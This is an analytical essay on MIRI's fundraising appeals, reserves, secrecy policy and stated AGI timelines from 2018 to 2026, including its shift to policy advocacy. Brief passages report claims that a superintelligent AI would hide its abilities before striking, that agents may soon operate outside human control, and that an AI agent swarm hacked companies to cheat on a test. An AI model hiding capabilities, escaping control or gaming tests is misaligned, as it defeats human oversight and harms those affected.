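In the update, MIRI also announced that it would make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", a policy that affected donors more than anything in the update about timelines. Results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI had begun the practice on a smaller scale in April 2017, when it decided to keep one exploratory programme private at least until late that year, partly to avoid bringing AGI closer and leaving less time for alignment research.

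MIRI was trying to produce what Soares called "deconfusion", by which he meant making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. As a ten-year-old he was confused about how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. Later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts that a student can now learn. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming" an AI system at a goal.

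Soares gave two main reasons for keeping such work private. First, MIRI was "in a hurry to decrease existential risk" and thought its researchers would make progress faster if they didn't have to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders who would get little from them. Second, insights into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. MIRI's researchers had found themselves avoiding ideas they hadn't yet checked for this danger, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside the group.

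Soares used two comparisons to consider how real the danger was. Interval arithmetic, a method of calculation that keeps track of the possible error, does nothing to speed up ordinary computing. If MIRI's results were like that, he thought, it should publish them widely. Probability theory can't classify photographs of cats on its own, but it was central to the development of machine learning. Soares thought MIRI's results might turn out to resemble either one, and that it was very hard to tell in advance which.

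This second reason for privacy grows weaker as timelines get shorter. Soares noted that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how anyone built it. He supported the policy anyway, because he would not commit MIRI to a course "that is safe only in worlds where timelines are short". So MIRI adopted the policy partly because it was in a hurry and partly because AGI might be a long way off. That is reasonable for an institute whose staff disagreed about the date, but it means donors couldn't treat the secrecy as a sign that MIRI privately expected AGI soon.

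### What donors could still check

Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for potential donors to judge whether MIRI's work was worth supporting. He expected MIRI to accept this drawback, probably in full, and said it could now do so because money was less of a bottleneck than before.

In its April 2017 post, before the policy, MIRI graded its progress in five research areas from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) and compared the grades with Soares's earlier predictions. Of the ten predictions for 2015 and 2016, five were exactly right, two were too low and three were too high. MIRI was grading itself, but much of the work was public, so outsiders could dispute the grades. MIRI included no such grades in its 2018 and 2019 appeals.

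Donors could still see MIRI's budget, reserves, hiring and number of workshops, and could read its continuing work on the theory of agents, such as the *Embedded Agency* series. But they knew only the general themes of the new research directions, such as a search for foundations of optimization that would be easier to understand and align than those of existing machine learning, and couldn't see the results or tell whether there were any.

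One reviewer, who compared AI safety charities for donors every year, found this very awkward. The reviewer accepted that such research might need secrecy, and didn't want charities to publish dangerous ideas just to raise money. But donors can't fund people merely for saying that their secret work is good. A group might also publish nothing because it has nothing publishable, or because its members enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets. The reviewer had given to MIRI for many years but stopped in 2018, mainly because of the lack of disclosure and partly because of MIRI's large budget and reserves. One remedy the reviewer proposed was for major donors to read the private work and vouch for it to everyone else.

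MIRI had already conceded the main point, since Soares listed the difficulty for donors among the policy's drawbacks. Years later, a MIRI employee gave a fuller reply to someone who wanted basic facts about unpublished projects, such as the hours spent on them and whether they were still active. The employee confirmed that MIRI had adopted the policy for fear of speeding up AI, but said this was not why it didn't publish complete lists of its outputs and spending. The employee explained that MIRI saw itself as asking only one of two kinds of donors for money. This candid reply leaves the reviewer's objection largely unanswered. MIRI could have reported hours and abandoned projects without revealing any technical ideas, and those facts would have helped donors distinguish slow progress from none.

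In 2017, an outsider's praise helped MIRI win a larger grant from Open Philanthropy. That outsider had a published result to assess, but most donors had to rely on their trust in MIRI's staff for the new research.

### The 2019 appeal

A year later Soares addressed donors again, telling them through MIRI's appeal that research in 2019 had been "slower than expected". He was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusions, but he still had a sense of steady progress and expected exciting results on the core obstacles to alignment "reasonably soon". MIRI cautioned that years could pass between sizeable results in this kind of research.

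The appeal gives no date or probability for AGI. MIRI wrote that developers would need certain missing concepts to align their systems "down the road", a phrase that fits almost any timeline. It referred readers to the 2018 update for its overall strategy, and that update referred them to the April 2017 post. Donors who wanted MIRI's estimate for 2035 had to follow both references to find a figure that was more than two and a half years old, and MIRI didn't say whether it still held.

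MIRI asked for money so that it could keep hiring. It had added eight researchers in two years, with a ninth due in February 2020, and it planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021. Its spending had reached around $6 million, above the $4.4–5.5 million it had forecast a year earlier. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether MIRI expected any large grants that the fundraising total didn't show. MIRI (2019) replied that it had set its $1 million goal after accounting for every grant it knew of or thought very likely, but not uncertain ones. Open Philanthropy's grant of April 2020 was nearly thirteen times what the drive had raised.

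MIRI could have used its admission of slow progress to argue for urgency. If AGI is due at the same time as before and the research is taking longer, the work is further behind and needs help sooner. MIRI came close to this argument when it wrote that more researchers would mean faster progress. But slow progress might also mean that the ideas were poor, in which case more staff would help very little. Donors might have formed a view on which explanation was right if they could have read the research, but they had no access to it and had to rely on Soares's optimism about directions that MIRI later judged to have failed.

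## Years without a fundraiser, 2020 to 2024

MIRI planned another fundraiser for the end of 2020 but withdrew the announcement on 30 November without giving a reason. Its *November 2020 Newsletter* (2020) still invited donations and advised supporters to start clicking one second before Facebook's matching event opened the next morning, because the $2 million pool might last only two or three seconds.

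Bourgon explained the decision in MIRI's December review of the year. MIRI had already received strong support and its research was in transition, so it would wait to make its case to donors until its plans were "more solid". In a summary on the forum LessWrong, MIRI wrote that its "funding situation is good".

The year's income did not quite cover its costs, however. Bourgon listed $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else, or roughly $6.4 million in all. He expected MIRI to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, partly because it had moved staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. MIRI might well have asked for money to cover the $1 million gap if it had had a research plan it believed in, so the lack of one probably mattered about as much as the healthy bank balance in its decision not to fundraise.

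### The research that "largely failed"

Soares reported in the same review that the private search for more alignable foundations for AI, begun in 2017, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares didn't know whether it had failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory.

Another reason he gave for giving up this line of research was that MIRI had been moving too slowly, given its sense of how far off AGI might be and how hard alignment was. The field was "working under a deadline", he wrote, so it was better to drop a slow project and look for one that might finish in time. He named no year, but this is more direct than anything about time in the three preceding appeals. MIRI published it in the same document in which it told donors there would be no fundraiser.

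### The gifts of 2020 and 2021

MIRI could afford to regroup because of a few very large gifts. Its own announcements give these amounts:

| Announced | Donor | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7,703,750 | Two years |
| April 2020 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $300,000 | Half of what MIRI had expected |
| April 2020 | Long-Term Future Fund | $100,000 | None stated |
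| December 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $903,000 | Total for the year |
| May 2021 | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $15,592,829 | Spread over 2021 to 2025 |
| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4,378,159 | None stated |

These add up to about $29 million, roughly five times what the six fundraisers from 2015 to 2019 raised in total. Ben Delo did not supply his expected share of the Open Philanthropy grant. MIRI later added a note that Open Philanthropy had dropped the partnership with him and that other funders had provided the money.

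The anonymous investor had given MIRI $1.01 million in 2017. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the new gift came as tokens that MIRI sold immediately, and MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of it each year from 2021 to 2024. The last $5,592,829 became available only in 2025. MIRI compared the arrangement to a multi-year grant in its *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021). Buterin's gift arrived unexpectedly the day before MIRI announced it.

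For 2021, MIRI could draw on about $4.4 million from Open Philanthropy, $2.5 million from the investor and $4.4 million from Buterin, and it expected to spend $6 million to $7.5 million. That November, MIRI again said it would hold no formal fundraiser. In the following years it spent less than it had planned for 2021. Its spending was lowest in 2022, at $5.4 million, and the investor's yearly $2.5 million covered nearly half of that.

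### Whether the alarm faded when the appeals stopped

A sceptical reader of MIRI's appeals may suspect that it raises alarm mainly to raise money. The years from 2020 to 2024 offer a rough test, because MIRI ran no fundraisers then, and its alarm should have weakened if money were the main motive.

MIRI's warnings grew stronger in these years. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he considered the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI later quoted the passage as an example of its outlook at the time. On 1 April 2022 he published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". Later that year, in *AGI Ruin*, he described alignment as a problem with a time limit, because weaker and weaker groups, with smaller shares of the world's computing power, would become able to build AGI. He argued that restraint by the most powerful groups would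 only delay that limit. In early 2023 he took his warnings to much larger audiences through an interview on the cryptocurrency show Bankless and an article in *TIME*. MIRI sent its supporters no newsletter between July 2022 and April 2024, as MIRI (2024) acknowledged when it resumed.

### "Death With Dignity"

Yudkowsky argued in the April post that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment or even try very hard. He said that since survival was out of reach, people should aim to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". He defined dignity as an increase in the log odds of survival.

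The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from a 50% chance to 67% adds one bit, and so does going from 0.1% to 0.2%. On this measure the two improvements are equally worthwhile, which gives a person in a nearly hopeless situation a reason to keep working. But a donor who cares about the chance of survival itself would value going from 50% to 67% about 167 times as highly. If Yudkowsky was right about how bad things were, a donation to alignment research would raise the chance of survival by very little.

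This makes the post an odd piece of fundraising. Yudkowsky presented a frightening problem without the promising solution that a charity usually offers. He wrote that MIRI hadn't solved alignment, dismissed the prospects of other researchers' work, and added that he was taking some time partly off after burning himself out. He also considered whether his side should gain resources from its supporters by lying to them that there was more hope than there was. He rejected the idea, partly because liars lose the ability to coordinate with anyone.

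The date made it hard to tell how serious Yudkowsky was in the post. Near the end, an imagined reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then corrects himself and calls it a preview of what he might need to say later. He then tells the reader to work out what is true. One commenter asked whether MIRI stood by the post and couldn't tell whether the reply was sarcastic.

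A MIRI employee soon wrote a clarification, endorsed by Yudkowsky and Soares, explaining that the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes but the rest was an honest account of Yudkowsky's views. The employee added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to think in terms of dying with dignity. Its researchers did not all share Yudkowsky's pessimism. In a survey about a year earlier, five of them had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. A researcher who sees a one-in-three chance of avoiding catastrophe has a much stronger case for funding than one who sees a one-in-fifty chance.

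So the post is good evidence of what Yudkowsky believed in 2022, but not of MIRI's strategy. Nearly two years later, a commenter on MIRI's strategy update cited the post as a reason to doubt that MIRI's public statements were honest enough. Someone replied that the post had been "needlessly confusing" but not dishonest.

### Other uses of alarm

MIRI ran no formal fundraisers from 2020 to 2024, but it kept its donation page open, took part in matching events and received grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its earlier public campaigns had supplied only a small part of its income.

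Alarm can also attract people and attention. One reader of the April post wrote that it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. But a reply titled *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* called the framing demotivating and depressing. Another commenter thought it hardly mattered that many people disliked Yudkowsky, because those who liked him liked him enough to donate.

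Public attention can lead to donations years later, so a patient fundraiser might have spent 2022 and 2023 building an audience for 2025. When MIRI (2025) opened its next fundraiser, it told supporters that the mission was going well because a new book had started wide public discussion of the danger. An employee answering questions about that appeal also cited the book and its publicity as evidence that MIRI could succeed at something new.

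The timing also has a less suspicious explanation. The gifts of 2020 and 2021 promised MIRI several years of money, which may have made its leaders more candid about the failure of its research and their belief that humanity will probably die. If so, the earlier appeals might have used milder language partly because MIRI needed donations.

On balance, the test counts against the suspicion that MIRI made its warnings more alarming whenever it needed to fill a fundraiser. It can't rule out that MIRI was using the warnings to attract donations later. But Yudkowsky came close to telling future donors that their money was unlikely to save anyone, and he would have had little reason to do so if that were the plan.

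### The fundraiser MIRI dropped in 2024

MIRI had meanwhile decided to put public communication and policy ahead of research. It planned a formal fundraiser for the end of 2024, its first in five years, but dropped that one too. In its year-end update, MIRI (2024) told supporters that it had just over two years of reserves and did not urgently need more funds.

MIRI had expected its reserves to cover less than two years of spending by then. But its 2024 spending was lower than planned, at a projected $5.6 million, and its investments had gained value in a good year for the markets. It now expected to end the year with $16 million. If MIRI had hired faster or share prices had fallen, it might have made a public appeal that December, and donors could easily have mistaken the appeal for news about AI.

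In the same update, MIRI told donors that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. It gave no date, so the statement is only weak evidence of how soon MIRI expected a catastrophe.

MIRI did give donors one reason to act within the next few months, and it didn't depend on when AGI would arrive. MIRI didn't know whether the people who had paid for its alignment research in 2019 would also pay for communications and policy. Raising money might be easier, because the new case was simpler and more people had heard of the danger. If it turned out to be harder, MIRI would have to change its plans drastically. Early gifts, or even expressions of interest, would help it judge how fast to hire.

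On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader found it unusual that the update gave barely any details of MIRI's work that year, and asked why donors should choose MIRI over other groups working on AI risk. A member of MIRI's communications team conceded that the post was light on details, because MIRI had spent much of the year on hiring and on projects it had not yet announced. They thought it reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made "a proper call for funds next year".

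### What two years of reserves can show

MIRI generally aims to hold at least two years of spending in reserve, and in 2024 it kept most of that money in a broad range of US and foreign stocks and bonds. These investments don't necessarily show when MIRI expected AGI to arrive, though one could argue that people who expected the world to end soon would spend their savings instead of investing them.

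There are ordinary reasons to keep the money. Staff are easier to hire and keep if their salaries don't depend on next month's donations. MIRI's income was also irregular. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave half of what MIRI had counted on in 2020, while Buterin gave $4.4 million without warning. Open Philanthropy had covered about 60% of the budget for two years, and in 2024 MIRI wasn't sure which of its past funders would give again.

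The last part of the anonymous gift, equal to about 35% of the $16 million, wasn't available for MIRI to spend until 2025. MIRI didn't say whether its reserves included this money, but they probably did. If so, a donor's decision in 2021 accounts for about a third of them.

Two years is also too short to distinguish most timelines. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers and found a median estimate of nine years to AGI, as defined in a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one researcher who answered 52. The table below compares that median with others, assuming for simplicity that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does.

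| Median time to AGI | AGI within 2 years | AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 24% | 94% |
| 9 years | 14% | 79% |
| 30 years | 5% | 37% |
| 50 years | 3% | 24% |

People who thought AGI had an even chance of arriving within five years would still see a 75% chance that MIRI could spend its reserves before then. They could sensibly keep two years of salaries in reserve, as could people who expected AGI in fifty years. An endowment meant to last twenty years would be better evidence of when MIRI expected AGI, because anyone with a median estimate of nine years would expect most of that period to fall after AGI arrived.

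The target's history also suggests that MIRI didn't base it on AGI timelines. MIRI already had two years of reserves in mind in 2016, when Soares thought smarter-than-human AI could be 15 years away or 150. It had the same target in 2024, after its researchers' median estimate had fallen to nine years.

MIRI's investments give little evidence of when it expected AGI. A broad mix of stocks and bonds is a common way to hold money for a few years, and someone who expected AI to make companies much more profitable before it became dangerous might hold the same shares. MIRI didn't publish the split between stocks and bonds, which would at least show how soon it expected to need the cash.

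The reserves matter to a donor who expects AGI soon. MIRI already had enough money for the next two years, so a dollar given in December 2024 would mostly have funded work in 2027, unless the donation led MIRI to hire sooner. Given the nine-year median in the table, there was about a 14% chance that AGI would arrive before MIRI spent that dollar.

MIRI's spending, like its savings, is a misleading guide to its sense of urgency. Between 2019 and 2023, MIRI spent the most in 2020 and the least in 2022, the year "Death With Dignity" appeared. It had too few plans it believed in, and moving faster would not have produced more.

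## Urgency as a political window: the new strategy of 2024 and the 2025 fundraiser

By January 2024 MIRI had a plan again. Bourgon announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. He and his colleagues thought it very unlikely that alignment research would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and they had become slightly more hopeful about politics. In the strategy update, MIRI gave three developments of 2023 as reasons for the change:

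- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some of the staff had expected.
- The public and policymakers reacted more reasonably to warnings of extinction than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* drew more traffic than any other page on the magazine's site for a week.
- Respected scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave warnings of their own, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that treated extinction from AI as a global priority.

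The first of these concerns the pace of AI, and the other two concern who was willing to listen. MIRI was still pessimistic, writing that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

### A worldwide halt and an off switch

MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The proposal didn't set a number of years for the halt, which would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users.

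If governments weren't ready for an immediate halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI explained in its 2024 communications strategy that this would require international controls on computing power and a quick procedure for using them. An off switch would be worth having whether AGI was five years away or forty, since governments could build it now and decide later whether to use it. An immediate halt is harder to justify to someone who expects AGI in forty years, who would see it as giving up decades of useful progress.

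The strategy's main aim was nevertheless the halt, which appeared under the heading "Shut it Down". MIRI's communications manager feared that ordinary political bargaining would turn any law into an ineffective compromise. She wanted policymakers to understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their children, and she rejected advice to be more diplomatic.

One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the change of priorities. In a footnote to the January update, she argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. She expected more from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Almost three years later no government had agreed to a halt, so she was right to doubt quick success, though this doesn't show that more research would have achieved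 anything either.

### How soon MIRI meant by "soon"

In the January update, MIRI wrote that it expected humanity to develop smarter-than-human AI "soon". It explained in a footnote that there was a lot of uncertainty, but that it was "a very live possibility that AGI is only a few years away", and that AGI no longer seemed likely to be 30 or more years off. In the same footnote, MIRI cited the staff poll of autumn 2023, which had a median of nine years, and added that most of the researchers had answered less than ten years.

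MIRI also wrote that its staff "already had short timelines" before GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Donors could not have learned this from the appeals of 2017 to 2019, though the staff may have formed this view after the last of them.

MIRI's other statements of 2024 convey urgency without giving a date. In the communications strategy, MIRI wrote that "the clock is ticking" because companies were still training more powerful systems while sweeping legislation was still far off. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI expressed pessimism about solving alignment "in time". MIRI stated its aim of a halt "before it is too late" in the strategy and again in the communications team's review of 2024, where it called the goal ambitious for a team that had started the year with two people.

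In a September briefing, MIRI (2024) argued that humanity should delay superintelligence "as soon as we can for as long as necessary", because a "wait and see" policy would probably be fatal. It said a superintelligent adversary would hide its abilities until it could strike decisively. The communications strategy similarly argues against spending effort on demonstrations of frightening AI, because by the time anyone could demonstrate the most worrying abilities, it would be too late. Like Yudkowsky's essay on the missing fire alarm, both arguments concern the lack of a clear warning and would apply whatever the timeline.

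MIRI was more specific in its 2025 position paper, *The Problem*. It wrote that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within "the next year or two", and "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away. These statements roughly fit the staff poll. Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI, the poll's median implies about a 14% chance that AGI arrives within two years and a 21% chance that it takes more than twenty. The comparison is loose because AI more capable than any human is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI.

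A critic commenting on *The Problem* on LessWrong asked whether MIRI's conclusion would change if people had three years to work on near-human AGI before it became obviously superintelligent. The critic thought this would make it far more complicated to judge whether AI would take over. The delay would also give governments time to react to AGI they could see, so the chance to act might not end when AGI arrived.

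### What the December 2025 appeal contains about time

The appeal's central claim comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which likewise gives no date. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Because the claim is conditional, a person could accept it while expecting superintelligence in 2100. But it covers only methods like today's, and the further away superintelligence is, the more likely researchers are to build it by other methods. The claim is therefore most alarming for someone who already expects superintelligence within a decade or two.

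MIRI then told donors that the leading companies were "explicitly rushing to create superintelligence" and that the world needed to stop the race. This describes the companies' aims, not how soon they will succeed. Companies can race towards something that turns out to be thirty years away, as some developers of driverless cars and fusion reactors have done. But large companies don't usually spend heavily on a goal they believe to be fifty years off, so the race is weak evidence for shorter timelines, though MIRI didn't use it that way in the appeal.

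MIRI reassured readers twice in the appeal that superintelligence "doesn't exist yet". The statement gives a reason for hope, since people can still prevent its creation, and it is consistent with any forecast that puts superintelligence's arrival after December 2025.

The only forecast about the coming years appears late, in the section on funding. MIRI called its work incredibly high-priority and added that "the next few years may be an especially important window of opportunity". It didn't explain why the window might close. The next sentences are about how much the world had changed and whether past funders would pay for the new work.

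MIRI gave evidence that the window was open. Its conversations with policymakers felt more productive than a year earlier, and several members of Congress had told MIRI that the book influenced their thinking. Bourgon had just testified to a Canadian House of Commons committee. MIRI also wrote that the ranks of concerned politicians were growing "by the day". If that trend continued, though, politicians would be easier to persuade in 2028 than in 2025, and a donor might do better to wait. To justify haste, MIRI needed a reason to expect the trend to reverse or to think that 2028 would be too late.

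### Whether the window depends on short timelines

A donor who expects AGI in forty years could still believe that the next few years matter most for policy, because politicians may lose interest and the first laws on a new technology can last for decades. In its January 2024 update, MIRI similarly argued that even if policymakers weren't yet ready to halt large training runs, it might be a critical time to set precedents and do groundwork that they could build on after a serious but survivable AI disaster. On that view, the money has to come before such a disaster, because there would be too little time to draft a careful treaty right after it.

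MIRI could have made other arguments of this sort in the appeal. AI companies may gain political influence as more of the economy depends on them. Advanced chips may also spread to more places, which would make a halt harder to enforce each year. Both would give donors a reason to act early even if AGI were far off.

However, a donor with a long timeline should also expect other windows. ChatGPT made politicians more interested in AI in 2023, and further advances would probably interest them again. Suppose that each window gives the same chance of a lasting halt. The table shows how much the present window adds to the overall chance of success, first if it is the only one and then if six more follow.

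| Chance of success in each window | Added by this window if it is the only one | Added if six more follow |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 percentage points | 3.7 percentage points |
| 20% | 20 percentage points | 5.2 percentage points |

MIRI's pessimism about politics strengthens its case for acting now. If each attempt will probably fail, later political windows are a poor substitute for this one, so using it is almost as valuable to a donor who expects AGI late as to one who expects it soon. Missing this window would matter less if later attempts were more likely to succeed.

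But a donor could also save the money, earn interest and give it when the next window opens. If the windows are equally good and AGI is far away, there is no reason to prefer the first. MIRI's argument therefore needed the word "especially", because a window in 2026 must be better than later ones, either because a halt is becoming harder to achieve or because there won't be many more windows. The second reason is a claim that AGI will arrive soon. A halt agreed in 2028 would also have to survive about ten US presidential terms before it prevented anything in 2068, and a public that had heard warnings of imminent death for forty years might well have stopped listening.

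So a political window can be urgent without short timelines, but that argument requires a claim about chips, companies or politicians' attention that MIRI left out of the appeal. Most readers would probably have assumed the simpler explanation, that superintelligence may arrive within a few years, which also best matches MIRI's published estimates.

Political windows are hard to predict. When MIRI first put more effort into public communication, one supporter thought Congress might be unusually eager to learn about AI for the next few months. In December 2025, MIRI still said there was a window and now expected it to last for years.

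### Where the $6 million target came from

MIRI based its fundraising target on the gap between its reserves and two years of spending. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million in reserve. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, so two years of spending would require $16 million, $6 million more than its expected reserve. In its December newsletter, MIRI said it had enough money for 15 months and wanted enough for 24.

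MIRI didn't know how quickly it would grow, so its budget was uncertain. The median estimate included $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which was now mostly policy work. Spending could exceed $10 million if MIRI hired faster. The stretch target was therefore $10 million, which would have brought reserves to $20 million, enough for two years at the higher rate.

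The increase from $7.1 million to $8 million is about 13%, which is fairly modest for an institute that thinks the next few years may be especially important. MIRI told donors it was unsure whether to hire one or two more people for its communications team or many more, partly because it didn't know how much money it would have.

The change in reserves also explains why MIRI appealed for donations in 2025 but not in 2024. In 2024 it had expected to hold $16 million, the same sum it was trying to reach in 2025.

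The $10 million figure also makes it almost certain that the $16 million included the last $5.6 million of the anonymous cryptocurrency gift. Otherwise, MIRI should have had at least $14.5 million left after a year of spending, much more than it expected.

### What the donations can and cannot show

Donors gave $1,802,437, about 41% of the $4.4 million MIRI had asked them for. The $1.6 million match brought the total to $3,402,437. In its retrospective, MIRI also gives the total as $3,409,437, but the two parts add up to the lower figure.

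An anonymous donor contacted MIRI in January 2026 and gave $2.9 million to reach the goal. Moskovitz's $10 million followed shortly. The table adds each sum to the $10 million MIRI expected in reserve, ignoring investment returns and spending in the meantime.

| After adding | Reserves | Months of spending at $8M a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10.0M | 15 |
| Gifts from December's donors | $11.8M | 18 |
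| The match | $13.4M | 20 |
| The anonymous gift | $16.3M | 24 |
| Moskovitz's gift | $26.3M | 39 |

MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, but two donors made that unnecessary. Moskovitz gave more than five times as much as the roughly 350 December donors combined.

As in 2024, large reserves weakened the case for further donations. At $8 million a year, $26.3 million would last until about spring 2029, and an extra dollar given in 2026 would mostly pay for work after that. But MIRI planned to use the money to hire more confidently and attempt larger projects, so it would run out sooner.

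The donors' reasons for giving are mostly unknown, so the December result is not a reliable measure of how many people believed MIRI's warning. About 71% of their money arrived on or after 25 December, when the match was about to expire and many Americans were making gifts for the tax year. Even someone who expected AGI soon had no strong reason to give earlier in the month. If the median forecast for AGI is nine years away and the yearly chance is constant, the probability of it arriving during any four weeks is about 0.6%.

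The match seems to have encouraged donations. MIRI's first count, in January, came to just over $1.6 million, almost exactly the amount it needed to claim the whole grant. Cheques, employer contributions and other payments that arrived later raised the total to $1.8 million. MIRI wrote that many donors had rallied at the end to secure the match.

The 195 new donors gave 38% of the money, or about $3,500 each, while the 155 returning donors gave about $7,200 each. These averages are rough because MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person. The new donors may have come because of the book, or they may have heard of MIRI at any time since its previous fundraiser six years earlier, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. MIRI had asked whether people who had paid for mathematics would also pay for publicity. Some did, but the figures don't show how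 many former supporters had decided against it.

MIRI's own explanation for a possible shortfall was cryptocurrency, whose prices had been down for much of the last quarter of 2025.

Donors who questioned MIRI on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted evidence of competence. One asked which past projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and what they implied about future ones. A MIRI employee answered that the early theoretical research and the book had each been a "slam dunk", while the large research effort that ended in 2020 and 2021 had been a good bet that produced essentially nothing. The employee couldn't offer analogies to help outsiders judge the next projects, because MIRI intended to try things it had never tried. Even a donor who fully accepted that there was a political window could still have found this answer poor.

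The same employee said they had the impression that MIRI had allies who would fund specific projects if its money fell short and it made a good case. That weakens the argument for a small donor to give immediately. A month later, someone supplied the missing $2.9 million. Nobody outside MIRI can tell whether that person would have given more if the December donors had given less.

The anonymous donor wanted to complete MIRI's goal, which is the clearest reason recorded for any of these gifts. MIRI didn't report why Moskovitz gave. MIRI could have learned how much the window or the date of AGI influenced the other donors only by asking them, or by sending some supporters an appeal without the sentence about the next few years and comparing the results.

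### What MIRI has said about the remaining time since June 2026

MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), the newsletter of 30 June, called the moment "an excellent time" to ask political representatives to support an international halt, because Anthropic had just written that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, and the press had covered the statement widely. The newsletter also introduced a paper on policy for a world in which AI is on track to surpass humans "in the near future", without defining the phrase.

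Interest grew much faster that September, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that his post had more than 110 million views and that extinction had become a question for lawmakers and investors. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a ban on superintelligence with 20-year prison sentences, Barack Obama was urging Democrats to focus on AI risk, and the heads of several leading AI companies supported a slower pace. President Trump was still resisting calls for a slowdown.

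This supports MIRI's forecast that the next few years might offer an unusual political opportunity, but it doesn't yet show that governments will use it. It also suggests that the political window is hard to separate from the AGI timeline, because part of the alarm came from what AI was already doing. Noahpinion suggested that Coxon's post may have spread so widely because AI had solved a famous mathematical problem, a swarm of AI agents had hacked several companies to cheat on a test, or AI had obviously become much more capable.

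That month Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien marked the book's anniversary with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), in which they gave away a thousand electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and asked for "all hands on deck". Later that autumn MIRI published the post "Meeting the moment" and a statement by its researcher Aaron Scher, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on the institute's behalf. The statement begins by noting that policymakers had only recently learned of a danger MIRI had described for two decades. In a separate memo, MIRI predicted that AI agents would "soon" become self-sufficient and able to operate outside human control. MIRI had given a range for "soon" in a 2024 footnote, but the memo's opening gives none.

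MIRI's November 2026 advertising campaign emphasized the race between companies rather than a date for AGI's arrival. Bourgon, quoted in *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), objected that companies were racing to build superintelligence and that the public had never agreed to the risks. In rcc's view, the campaign's video would persuade few newcomers because it didn't define superintelligence or explain why superintelligence would kill anyone.

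Soares was much more definite when he spoke for himself. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reported in October that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction in less than ten years above 50%. He must therefore think it more likely than not that someone will build AI capable of this within ten years. That would put his median for such AI before the end of 2036, at most a few years later than the median of MIRI's 2023 poll, which pointed to 2032.

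Soares's retirement savings are weaker evidence than the headlines suggest. He hadn't paid into his 401(k) for a decade when Tech Times UK published *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026), a title that could describe a recent decision. He stopped around 2016, when he still thought smarter-than-human AI could be 15 years away or 150. The account was also from his old job at Google, so he may have stopped partly because he left.

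In early December 2026, when MIRI would normally have been running a year-end fundraiser, its latest updates did not include one. MIRI no longer needed the money, although politicians were paying more attention to extinction risk than a year earlier.

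## What Yudkowsky declines to say about dates, and what he has said

In 2026 Soares was willing to put the chance of extinction within ten years above 50%. Yudkowsky rarely gives a figure like that, and critics complain that he won't commit himself on timelines. The complaint could mean three different things:

- He won't name a year. A person can refuse to do this and still give odds for each decade, so a donor loses little.
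- He won't put his expectations into numbers. He may have strong hunches, but no percentages exist for a donor to ask for.
- He won't publish a probability distribution that he has already worked out. A donor then lacks information that he could easily supply.

Yudkowsky has plainly refused to name a year or put his expectations into numbers. There is much weaker evidence that he has a finished forecast and is keeping it private.

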